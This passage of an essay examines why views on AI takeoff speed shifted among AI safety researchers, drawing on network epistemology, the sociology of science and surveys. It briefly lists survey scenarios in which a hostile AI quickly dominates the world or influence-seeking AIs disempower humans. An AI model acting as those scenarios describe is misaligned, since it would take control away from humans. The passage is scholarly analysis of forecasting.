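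Sharing also helps, because two doctors who share see twice as many results in the same time. If doctors never shared results, each would have a 44% chance of staying with the worse treatment, whatever the others had found. Sharing works best when news spreads slowly enough that somebody is still testing the new treatment after others have lost faith in it, but eventually reaches everyone. A ring can do this because bad news has to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

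Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reply in *In epistemic networks, is less really more?* (2017) that the benefit of fewer connections depends on the model's parameters. It appears when the problem is hard and the data are few. If Dana and Emil each treat 50 patients between reports, for example, the chance of giving up falls below 2% if they share results and below 1% if they don't, because a run of bad luck seldom lasts for 50 patients.

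Zollman's original simulations used two options that were very hard to tell apart. If one treatment works 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, even 1,000 trials of the better one will produce fewer than 500 cures about 46% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that only robust results from such models should guide real communities, and that advising researchers to communicate less is a bad idea. Zollman later used two other models in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012) and found that more contact can help a group reach both agreement and truth, though not always.

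### A hard problem without trials

Takeoff looks like the kind of problem for which dense networks are dangerous, because the question is very hard and there is little data. The network also seems to have been dense, at least in its main centres. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many researchers work, live and socialise with the same people.

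However, takeoff researchers have no patients, so their nearest equivalent to trying the new treatment is developing a view by working out its arguments, looking for historical parallels and doing research that assumes it is true. If the people who hold a view stop doing this, everyone else hears less in its favour. Kokotajlo's "win by default" describes something like this. He never wrote his long rebuttal, which would have been the equivalent of running a trial.

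But the doctors' mistake is permanent only because they stop getting evidence that could correct it. AI companies were going to build and release new systems whatever safety researchers thought about takeoff, so researchers who had settled on a mistaken view would still have kept getting new evidence. That evidence would be less likely to correct them if, as Yudkowsky expected, the years before a fast takeoff look ordinary.

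The doctors in the model also have a familiar treatment to fall back on. Neither view of takeoff is a similar default, so we can't infer from the model which view a dense network would have favoured, only that the network might have agreed too early.

A flawed argument can also be easier to detect than misleading data. Dana can't tell from her records that she has had an unlucky run, but someone who reads Christiano's reasoning may find a flaw in it. This makes communication more valuable than it is in the model. Angere and Olsson add that a group needs communication when its members work on different parts of a question. The takeoff debate draws on economic history, machine learning and theories of self-improvement, and few people know all of these well.

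### The case for staying close

People inside the community often defend its closeness as a way of checking ideas quickly. Transformer, whose main funder is also a large funder of AI safety, presents this case alongside the criticisms. It credits LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for alignment research, with detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues seldom offer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been selecting people for a new team, says applicants he already knows are much easier to judge.

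*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* defends the wider movement. Its author used to wonder whether effective altruists had adopted their main ideas by imitation, without vetting them properly. After getting to know some of the movement's leaders and going to work for Forethought, a research organisation, the author became much more confident in how they reach their views and was impressed by the amount of analysis behind them. This testimony is relevant because outsiders see little of that analysis. But the author came to trust the community more after joining it, which one would expect both if its reasoning is good and if people tend to adopt their colleagues' opinions.

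The argument from speed is strongest for mistakes that an informed reader can spot. A colleague who knows the subject may find within hours an error that a journal's reviewers would miss after months. The argument is weaker for assumptions that everyone in the group shares. According to Transformer, Krueger wrote in 2023 that when he asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Such rules keep out a lot of poor material, but they also make it less likely that someone who rejects the premises of the discussion will take part.

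The takeoff debate gives little support to this defence. The community had a public forum, interested readers and a clear target, yet Yudkowsky's point-by-point reply to Christiano took three and a half years to appear. People may have checked the argument quickly in private, but if so, outsiders and newcomers couldn't see the results.

### What the network account predicts

If contact between people caused the shift, opinion should have moved fastest where researchers met most often, and sometimes when there was nothing new to read. Opinion should instead have followed the arguments and results if evidence caused the shift, and someone who read them alone should have moved about as far as someone in a shared office. Speed alone is a poor way to tell which was the cause, because a dense network also passes on good evidence quickly. A better test compares how much people's views changed with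 how much new material they had seen.

Daniel's recollection that opinion had moved by the summer of 2017 fits the network account fairly well, unless the arguments published in 2018 were already circulating in private. The dates on private documents would help show whether they were.

The network account also predicts that a minority research programme will disappear before anyone has refuted it. This did not quite happen to fast takeoff, since MIRI never stopped expecting one, though having its own donors may have helped. People did defend fast takeoff much less, but the order of events differed from that in Zollman's model. His doctors stop testing a treatment because they no longer believe in it, whereas Kokotajlo still believed in a faster takeoff but didn't write his rebuttal. A yearly count of posts defending each view, compared with what people said they believed at the time, would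 show whether people stopped defending fast takeoff before they stopped believing in it. If they did, the model describes what happened poorly, and the drop in public defences needs another explanation.

People at the edge of the network, who know the arguments well but have few friends or colleagues in AI safety, may be the most informative to survey. Suppose they expected a slow takeoff about as often as insiders who had read the same material. If that result had a probability of 0.6 on the evidence-led account and 0.2 on the network account, it would favour the evidence-led account by 3 to 1. A large gap between the two groups would favour the network account, although some people are at the edge because they already disagreed with insiders.

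Hanson, the best-known person at the edge, had expected gradual progress since 2008. He can't have taken that view from the later consensus, but because he already held it, his opinion is not evidence about why insiders changed theirs. It would be more useful to compare people whose distance from the centre had little to do with their opinions, such as those who lived far from the Bay Area for family reasons and had read "Takeoff speeds" soon after it came out.

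## The strong programme: the same kinds of cause for true and false beliefs

The explanations so far assume that the more evidence accounts for a belief, the less social influence does, and vice versa. David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thought this was a mistake. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) he proposed a "strong programme" for the sociology of science, which looks for social causes behind every scientific belief, including the true ones.

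### Equal curiosity

Bloor worked in Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit with the sociologist Barry Barnes, a former research chemist, and the historian Steven Shapin, who had trained in genetics. Kuhn had influenced them deeply. They objected to explaining mistakes by politics, upbringing or prejudice while treating correct beliefs as if their correctness explained them. Bloor proposed four tenets instead, which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes partly in his own words:

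- causality: sociologists should study "the conditions which bring about belief or states of knowledge"
- impartiality: true and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones
- symmetry: "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs"
- reflexivity: all of this applies to sociology too

Symmetry requires a historian to explain Lavoisier's chemistry and Priestley's resistance to it by the same kinds of cause. A historian who looks into Priestley's training and temperament has to look into Lavoisier's as well, and one who credits Lavoisier's experiments has to ask what Priestley made of them. Impartiality alone would let a historian explain Lavoisier's chemistry by his experiments and Priestley's resistance by stubbornness.

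None of the tenets makes evidence irrelevant. Bloor wrote in 1976 that other causes would "cooperate" with social ones in producing belief. In *Sociology of knowledge* (1998), an encyclopedia article, he calls reasoning and sense experience necessary for scientific knowledge but not sufficient. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), he says symmetry means "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs and does not make them equally valid. A doctor can be equally curious about why one patient recovered and another died, and explain both with the same physiology, without thinking the two outcomes are equally good.

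### Skulls and neutrinos

Phrenologists believed, wrongly, that the shape of a person's skull reveals the strength of different mental faculties. They had many followers in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. In *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh* (1975), Shapin explained the dispute over phrenology by how it served the people involved. It suited middle-class reformers, while much of the university elite opposed it. This is an interest explanation, which holds that people accept a belief partly because it serves their aims.

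*A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate* (Cantor, 1975) accepts much of Shapin's history but denies that he explained the debate. Interests are also suspiciously easy to find. The philosopher William Hamilton attacked phrenology in the 1820s and won the university's Chair of Logic in 1836, so *Hamilton on Phrenology* attributes his attacks to personal ambition instead of class conflict.

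Evidence also influenced belief in phrenology. According to La Vie des idées, the lawyer George Combe at first accepted a published refutation of phrenology. He began to reconsider at a dinner party where Johann Spurzheim, one of phrenology's inventors, dissected a human brain. Combe later became phrenology's best-known British advocate. Seeing the dissection helped lead him to a false belief, which supports Bloor's view that we can't reserve evidence for explaining true beliefs.

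Andrew Pickering applied a similar approach to a belief that physicists still hold. In the early 1970s, physicists were looking for weak neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino hits another particle and remains a neutrino. In the weak interactions already known, the neutrino turned into a charged particle such as a muon. A neutral current leaves no muon, but stray neutrons can leave similar traces, so the physicists had to work out how many of their candidate events neutrons had caused.

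Theory affected what the physicists could find. One team had set up its detector to record only events with a muon, which would have excluded neutral currents. It changed the design only after others had stressed how important the search was. Members of another team, which used the Gargamelle bubble chamber, differed over which evidence convinced them. Some were convinced by a single photograph of a neutrino striking an electron, others by the positions of the candidate events in the chamber, which differed from those of the neutron events.

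Pickering concluded that physicists accepted neutral currents because they could "ply their trade more profitably" if the currents were real. The discovery gave theorists and experimenters a lot of work to do. He also thought that scientific communities tend to reject data that conflict with their commitments.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the critics' reading, in which physicists accepted neutral currents because neutrons could not account for all the candidates. David Cline, one of the experimenters, wrote that he didn't see "how to make these effects go away". The entry also points out that overthrowing a theory sometimes creates more work than keeping it. Pickering's two motives can then favour opposite conclusions, and a historian can pick whichever one fits the outcome. (Allan Franklin, Pickering's main opponent in this dispute, co-wrote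 the entry.)

The critics better explain why physicists came to believe in neutral currents. Cline's remark is what one would expect from someone who had tried and failed to get rid of the effect. But Pickering helps explain why anyone was looking, and one of the teams could not have collected its evidence without the change of design.

### When nobody agrees what a good test is

The sociologist Harry Collins made a more radical argument, which he called the experimenters' regress. To find out whether something exists, scientists need an instrument that works. They know an instrument works if it gives correct results, but they can't tell which results are correct until they know whether the thing exists.

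Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with a new kind of instrument. Six other experiments found nothing. Collins argued that these results did not refute Weber, because their instruments differed from Weber's and nobody knew what a successful detection should look like. On Collins's account, physicists settled the dispute by negotiation, influenced by their careers and other commitments.

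Franklin replies that Weber's critics had good reasons. They exchanged data and programs, and found no waves even using Weber's own method of analysis. They also sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, which Weber could not do with his. Weber had also made a programming error that produced false signals, and had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors when the recordings were four hours apart.

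Collins can answer that the test pulses might not have resembled gravitational waves. That is a fair objection to the calibration, but it doesn't explain away Weber's other mistakes. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments, and the signals were much too weak for Weber to have seen.

Scientists can often escape the regress by testing an instrument on something they already know. Giacomo Morpurgo, for example, was searching for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge. His apparatus at first gave a continuous range of charges, so he moved its plates further apart and then found only whole-number charges. Pickering thought Morpurgo had stopped adjusting because the result now fitted a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin points out that decades of experiments had shown that ordinary charge comes in whole units, so an apparatus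 that couldn't reproduce this was faulty whatever Morpurgo hoped to find.

Forecasting methods can't be tested on a known takeoff because there isn't one, and the two sides disagree about whether past technologies are a fair substitute. Someone who expects jumps sees AlphaGo Zero's rapid progress as a successful test, while someone who expects smooth progress may answer that few people had invested much in Go. Collins's regress is therefore a more serious problem for forecasting takeoff than for detecting gravitational waves. The best way out is to agree on a test in advance, as Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually did with the Mathematical Olympiad.

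Bloor did not go as far as Collins. He complained to Briatte that critics lump the two of them together, and said that Collins treats science as if it were seeing pictures in a fire. Bloor thought someone might fairly read a few of Collins's remarks as saying that evidence doesn't count, but that nobody could defend that reading of the strong programme.

### Do rational beliefs need a social explanation?

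In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed that sociologists should explain a belief only if its rational merits can't explain it. On this view, if Lavoisier accepted the oxygen theory because it fitted his measurements, a sociologist has nothing to add.

Barnes and Bloor answered that a community's standards decide what counts as rational, and that people make and teach these standards much as they do any others. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, accepts this but still rejects the symmetry principle. She argues that even if standards of reasoning have a social origin, some people hold a belief because they have checked it against those standards, while others adopt it blindly. She asks how a commitment to good reasoning could be the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. The phrase "same type" means almost nothing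 if it only means that both causes are ultimately social.

She is right, but her objection doesn't refute the whole principle. Combe looked at the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, and plenty of people hold true beliefs that they have never examined. So whether a belief is true doesn't settle what kind of cause produced it. But Bloor can't treat a belief someone has thought through and a belief someone has copied from others as having the same kind of cause, and this difference is the one that matters most in AI safety.

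Laudan's objection is about equally strong. A good argument can explain why someone changed her mind, and calling the argument "social" doesn't make it a worse explanation. But we can still ask why she found the argument good when an equally intelligent colleague did not, and her training may be part of the answer.

Critics also say that the programme refutes itself, because if social causes produce every belief, they produced Bloor's too, which leaves no reason to accept it. Bloor accepts that his own beliefs have social causes, as his reflexivity tenet requires. He replies that the objection wrongly assumes that social causes discredit a belief. This reply succeeds, because a belief can have social causes and still be true, as when children learn from their teachers that the earth is round.

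A harder version of the charge concerns rationality. Barnes and Bloor wrote in 1982 that no belief is really rational as opposed to "merely locally accepted as such". If so, a critic with different local standards has no reason to accept their arguments. Bloor told Briatte that his relativism only denies that knowledge is absolute, since theories are always conjectural, partial and open to revision. Hardly any scientist would disagree with that, but it is a much weaker claim than the one from 1982. The 1982 claim also doesn't help an outsider who wants to know whether AI safety's standards are any good, not just whether its members share them.

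### Why the same post persuades one reader and not another

Someone following Bloor would ask why particular people gave weight to particular evidence, rather than whether evidence or society caused the shift.

Suppose two researchers in 2017 give slow takeoff a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. Both then read "Takeoff speeds". One has studied economic history and thinks the post favours slow takeoff by 6 to 1, which brings her to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The other expects AI to be unlike any earlier technology. He thinks the post favours slow takeoff by only 1.5 to 1, and ends at odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

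The post explains why the first researcher changed her mind, and her training explains why she changed it more than he did. She would have stayed at 25% without the post, and would have reached only 33% if she had read it with his outlook. It makes little sense to say that evidence caused two-thirds of her new belief and society the rest, because the effect of each depended on the other.

But an outsider can still ask what she would have believed had the evidence been different. If she would have moved towards fast takeoff had historians found that most technologies arrive in sudden jumps, her view is driven by evidence, even though her training explains why she cares about history. If she would instead have dismissed the historians and found another argument for slow takeoff, her agreement tells us little about AI. This distinction is compatible with Bloor's four tenets.

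### Three beliefs about takeoff

Symmetry is most useful as a check on one's own explanations. People who expect a slow takeoff will be tempted to explain the older, fast-takeoff view by isolation and wishful self-importance, and the newer view by good arguments. Yudkowsky's supporters will be tempted to do the reverse. Bloor would have both groups consider how interests, training and institutions shaped each view, along with the evidence people had. The explanations below are guesses.

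Before 2015, belief in fast takeoff served an obvious interest because it made a small institute that worked on the mathematics in advance look extremely important. Many of the people involved knew more about philosophy and decision theory than about engineering, so reasoning about ideal agents probably impressed them more than software trends would have. They worked largely outside universities, writing on blogs and relying on private donations, and machine learning researchers seldom reviewed their arguments.

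The interest explanation doesn't explain Yudkowsky's own belief. He was writing about seed AI in 1998, two years before he co-founded the institute, whose original aim was to build such an AI. He can't have adopted the belief to justify an organisation that didn't exist yet. Interests might still explain why the belief spread or lasted, but that explanation would be doubtful if readers with machine learning experience and no tie to the institute had found the same arguments just as convincing.

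The shift to slow takeoff suited people who preferred to experiment on current systems, and made it easier to justify taking a safety job at an AI company. Company safety teams and machine learning conferences were also becoming more important alongside the forums. Funders may have mattered too. It is harder to explain the shift by people's training, since Shah pointed out that he, Christiano and others had not started out in machine learning. A more general habit of reasoning from trends and incentives may explain it better.

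The best test would be to compare when people adopted the belief with when they took their jobs. If most people came to expect a slow takeoff before they took jobs that suited the belief, the jobs did not cause it. The explanation would also be weaker if people in those jobs often still expected a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo is one example, since he worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and still expected a faster takeoff than Christiano did. His case alone doesn't refute the tendency, but a dozen like it would, because the field is so small.

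Since 2023, the renewed belief in an intelligence explosion has been useful to groups that often disagree. AI companies can raise money more easily if investors think AI systems will soon help build better ones, and safety advocates get more attention if the danger seems close. People who write software with AI every day also have a vivid impression of how much it speeds up their work. The companies hold most of the data on whether it speeds up AI research, so outsiders have to rely on what they choose to publish.

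This explanation would fail if researchers without a stake in the companies saw the same data and became equally confident. It would also fail if company employees readily lowered their estimates after disappointing results, even when that hurt their employer.

### What a theory of power can explain

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, give a much broader social explanation. They describe AI as a project through which technology companies and financiers gain wealth and power by controlling chips, data centres, capital and labour. They call many popular debates about AI "decoys" that draw attention away from this. One decoy is the idea that AI's progress is inevitable, which makes risky investments look necessary. Another is AI safety, because companies that warn of human extinction can present themselves as best placed to prevent it, while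 few people ask who gave them so much power.

This may help explain why an idea that a few bloggers once discussed found a much larger audience after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A company can benefit from a partly alarming belief about AI.

It explains much less about why people expect one kind of takeoff rather than another. Vertesi and colleagues write that the industry benefits whether people think artificial general intelligence is getting closer or further away, as long as they think it is inevitable. If that is right, the industry's interests are about equally compatible with both views of takeoff, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They also argue that critics who debate AI's capabilities strengthen the project. Promotion and criticism therefore both fit the account, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

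Timing is another problem, because Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008, long before there was much money in the subject. Even when a belief benefits investors, someone still has to show how that benefit affects what a researcher thinks. For example, companies might hire people who already hold the belief or give them more chances to speak in public.

Vertesi and colleagues are mainly trying to show who should be held to account, and they do not claim to explain individual forecasts. But a narrower version of their account could be tested. It might predict that executives announce shorter timelines in the months before they raise money and longer ones, or none, afterwards. If their forecasts instead changed in response to new results, regardless of when they were raising money, this version would be wrong.

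## Whether there was a consensus at all

All these explanations assume that people in AI safety came to agree on a slow takeoff. The testimony supports only the weaker claim that belief in a sudden takeoff became less common. The average view in a field can change a lot while its members still disagree, so their individual beliefs are worth checking.

### The survey of August 2020

The best data come from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they invited 135 researchers, mostly at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

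- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value.
- Influence-seeking AIs: developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and once these are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people actually want, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
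- War: developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and deliberate human actions cause the catastrophe.
- Misuse: somebody intentionally uses AI in a way that causes a catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for the "other" option was 20%.

The near-equal averages don't show that respondents agreed the scenarios were about equally likely. The mean for each of the six options would be about 17% if everyone gave them equal probabilities, but also if the field were split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. A typical answer would be 0 percentage points from the mean in the first case and about 28 in the second. In the survey, it was between 9 and 18 points away, depending on the scenario. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents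 thought that at least three of the options had a probability of 10% or less. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

None of the questions was about takeoff speed. The closest reference to it is the word "quickly" in the "Superintelligence" scenario, which also requires a single system, hostile goals and world domination. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could still give this scenario a low probability, for example if they expect several rival systems. Clarke and colleagues later thought it had been a mistake to name the scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many other scenarios.

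One result does bear on the shift. 69% of respondents said they now gave "Superintelligence" a lower probability than in their first year in the field. But, as Clarke and colleagues warn, they need not have changed their minds about takeoff. Suppose a researcher starts by giving a 6% chance to a "Superintelligence" catastrophe and 4% to all others, so that "Superintelligence" accounts for 60% of the danger. She later decides that war and misuse add another 10 percentage points. She still gives "Superintelligence" 6%, but it now accounts for only 30% of the danger.

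Even so, the 69% figure fits badly with Daniel's recollection that nearly everyone with a considered view in 2017 still held it in 2020. The true share may be higher, since people often forget how far their opinions have moved. Daniel could still be right if most of those who changed their minds did so before 2017, or within a few months of joining.

### Who answered

A survey of such a small field depends heavily on who takes part. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI put two questions to about 117 people: how likely was the future to be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely was this to happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted? He got 44 replies, with medians of 20% and 30%. On the second question, MIRI staff gave an average of 80%, while people who named another employer averaged 28%.

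Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of the 43 who named their employer in the August 2020 survey. The August survey therefore largely missed the organisation most firmly committed to a sudden takeoff. A direct question about takeoff in that survey would probably have made the field look more united than it was.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, but nobody from MIRI was available. Four said a "hard takeoff" was likely and one said it was unlikely. This wasn't one of his standard questions, and he warns that his counts show only how many people raised a view, so the number who thought a hard takeoff likely could be anywhere from 4 to 16.

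More recent surveys haven't filled the gap. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in existential risk published answers from 59 attendees, whose median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers did not ask how fast AI would advance after that. One critic complained that they had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos that argued for some of those ideas, and then reported that leaders agreed. The organisers replied that attendees had voted on which memos to highlight and that many had probably answered before reading them. Either way, a survey of invited guests can't easily show whether the wider field agrees.

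Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, came closer to the question. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Most worked at AI companies or universities, so they are only partly a sample of AI safety researchers. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over more of AI research. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

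The people in this study used words such as "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way, but differed widely on when one would happen and how quickly. Their shared vocabulary may be partly due to the interviewers, who defined "intelligence explosion" when the term first came up.

### One phrase, several forecasts

People in the takeoff debate didn't even share a definition of slow takeoff. Bostrom defines it as one that lasts decades or centuries. Christiano requires only that world output double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, a test that even perfectly smooth growth can fail.

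For example, suppose that humans produce a fixed output of 1, AI output triples every year, and total output is the sum of the two. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. The total roughly doubled over those four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would make up the small shortfall, so takeoff is slow.

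Now suppose that AI output grows fivefold every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1/3 to 5/3, which takes the total from 4/3 to 8/3. Over the previous four years, the total had risen by only a third. This takeoff is fast, although AI output grew at a constant rate without any sudden jump.

Christiano later raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from about 30% to between 40% and 50%. But he put nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, and his probability of a truly abrupt change had fallen below 10%. He would therefore seem to have moved towards Yudkowsky in a survey that used his definition, but away from him in one about sudden jumps.

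Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a detailed model of takeoff in 2023. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander had previously called this kind of scenario "slow" but now considers the term a mistake. If AI speeds up research gradually, it starts helping earlier, so it is further ahead at any given date than it would be if progress depended on one sudden insight.

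The label for Davidson's forecast depends on when one starts measuring takeoff. He thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would take between one and twelve months, which is moderate by Bostrom's standard. McLean calls a takeoff hard if AI that can do AI research leads to superintelligence within months, days or hours, so much of the same forecast would be hard by his standard.

Recent usage has moved further still. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra compares views by how quickly physical technology would advance once AI could do all of scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, AI improves itself to an unfathomable level within months while physical technology barely changes, then invents centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the slow view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but this depends on automating the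 physical side of AI production too, so the effects are visible earlier and the transformation takes years. Cotra thinks most people who aren't worried about existential risk expect no takeoff at all.

Four researchers could therefore all say in a survey that they expect a slow takeoff, yet have very different futures in mind. One might expect her grandchildren to deal with superintelligence, while another expects it within a year of AGI. They would disagree about whether governments could pass a law in time, which is much of the reason for asking about takeoff speed. Miller's calibration condition excludes this kind of agreement because "slow takeoff" is too vague.

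Careful wording helps. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked a more definite question: if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, how likely is AI progress to then become more than three times faster? The respondents were 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Eighteen people are too few to show what a field believes, but anyone could put the same question to more people in it.

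Vague questions also deter careful respondents. When CaML, a group that studies alignment, published a set of polls on disputed issues, one reader replied that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions.

These sources are reasonable evidence that fewer people in AI safety expected a single system to take over the world very quickly. There is much less evidence that they agreed on what to expect instead. Explaining the shift therefore means explaining why belief in one scenario declined, which is easier than explaining a new consensus.

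### Private beliefs and public ones

Even a well-worded survey records only what people are willing to say. People may misrepresent what they want or believe because of social pressure, which Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Public opinion can then change suddenly while private opinion stays the same.

Suppose ten researchers privately doubt that takeoff will be sudden. Ada will say so whatever the others do. Bruno will speak once one person has spoken, Clara once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If Bruno instead waits for two people, only Ada ever speaks, although nobody's private opinion has changed. Kuran used a model like this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

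"Takeoff speeds" might have acted like Ada, by making it respectable to voice doubts people already had. That would fit Daniel's impression that few individuals changed their minds. But neither Daniel nor Garfinkel describes people hiding a belief in slow takeoff, and Hanson had been openly defending that view since 2008.

The little evidence available points to pressure in the other direction. One respondent to the August 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving probabilities of around 65% where he expected reputable colleagues to give 10%. He worried about making himself or the community look weird, but gave his real numbers anyway. Bensinger similarly suggested that pessimists avoid publishing estimates because they would sound like prophets of doom. His anonymised survey produced higher risk estimates than most public ones. But three earlier anonymised surveys had produced lower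 estimates than his, which is hard to explain if anonymity is why his were high. These estimates also concerned risk rather than takeoff, though people who expected a sudden takeoff may have felt the same pressure.

People can also misjudge each other's views without anyone lying. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but think most of the others hold a different one. In a 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student to be. Each had seen other students join in and took this as a sign of how those students felt.

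Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, looked for errors of this sort among about 125 alignment researchers. They asked respondents how far they agreed with various statements, and then how far they thought the community agreed. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did. They also thought the community regarded safety work and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, a view most respondents rejected. However, they predicted each other's views on which research directions were promising very well.

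The result on AGI resembles Garfinkel's suspicion that people had underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent researchers were. In both cases, people thought their colleagues were more alarmed than those colleagues really were. If people made the same mistake around 2016, some may have deferred to a consensus on sudden takeoff that hardly existed.

Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. The respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, so they may have been right about the community and wrong only about the people who answered the survey. The survey did not ask about takeoff.

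Bensinger's survey provides a smaller test. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) put the chance above 10% when asked a similar question. He thought views had probably changed since 2017, but admitted that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

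### Who sounds most certain

An outsider may also overestimate agreement by listening to people who are committed to a field but don't do its research. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions went into them. People who were committed to the missiles but did not do this work were much more confident. Those who distrusted the enterprise or favoured a rival weapon were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the confident group forms a dip in the middle, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

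In AI safety, the people in the trough would be those who rely on a view of takeoff without having worked on it, such as a grantmaker with a strategy to defend or a student choosing a career. Christiano's stated probabilities and the low confidence ratings in the August 2020 survey fit the near side of the trough. Yudkowsky is an exception, since he did as much as anyone to develop the arguments for fast takeoff and was very sure of his conclusion. Nobody has put the same questions to people further from the work.

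If there is a trough, outsiders are likely to think the field is more confident than it is, because the people who summarise research for policymakers and journalists often use it rather than produce it. A survey could check for a trough by asking people for a probability and how many hours they have spent on the question.

### Detecting a gap

The most direct way to detect preference falsification is to ask a random subset of respondents to sign their answers and let the rest answer anonymously. If 60% of signed answers and 40% of anonymous ones favoured slow takeoff, people would seem to be overstating their support. With 75 respondents, though, a gap of less than about 23 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Anonymity is also weaker in a small field, where someone's employer and job may be enough to identify them.

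The comparison has to use similar people. CaML first puts its questions to a small panel of researchers who answer privately, and then opens them to a wider online community. If the two sets of answers differ, the panel may have spoken more freely, or its members may know more about the subject.

A list experiment protects people better. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I expect a sudden takeoff." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer. However, if individual counts typically vary by about one statement, an estimate of 40% from 75 respondents could be off by more than 40 points in either direction. The method therefore works for national surveys, which can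 reach many more people, but hardly for AI safety.

In 2004, the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The answer then earns

ln(actual share who give it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions. Suppose that 40% of researchers answer "fast" and 60% "slow", but everyone had predicted 25% and 75%. "Fast" earns ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and "slow" earns ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. An answer does well if it is more common than people expected.

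This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that the share who believe in fast takeoff is either 20% or 60%, with equal probability. Dana believes in fast takeoff. She is three times as likely to hold that belief if the share is 60%, so she gives 60% a 75% chance and expects a share of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. By the same reasoning, Emil, who believes in slow takeoff, expects only 33%. Dana therefore thinks people like Emil underestimate how common her view is. If everyone else is honest, Dana's expected score is about 0.11 for answering "fast" and −0.19 for "slow", while Emil's is about 0.05 for "slow" and −0.28 for "fast".

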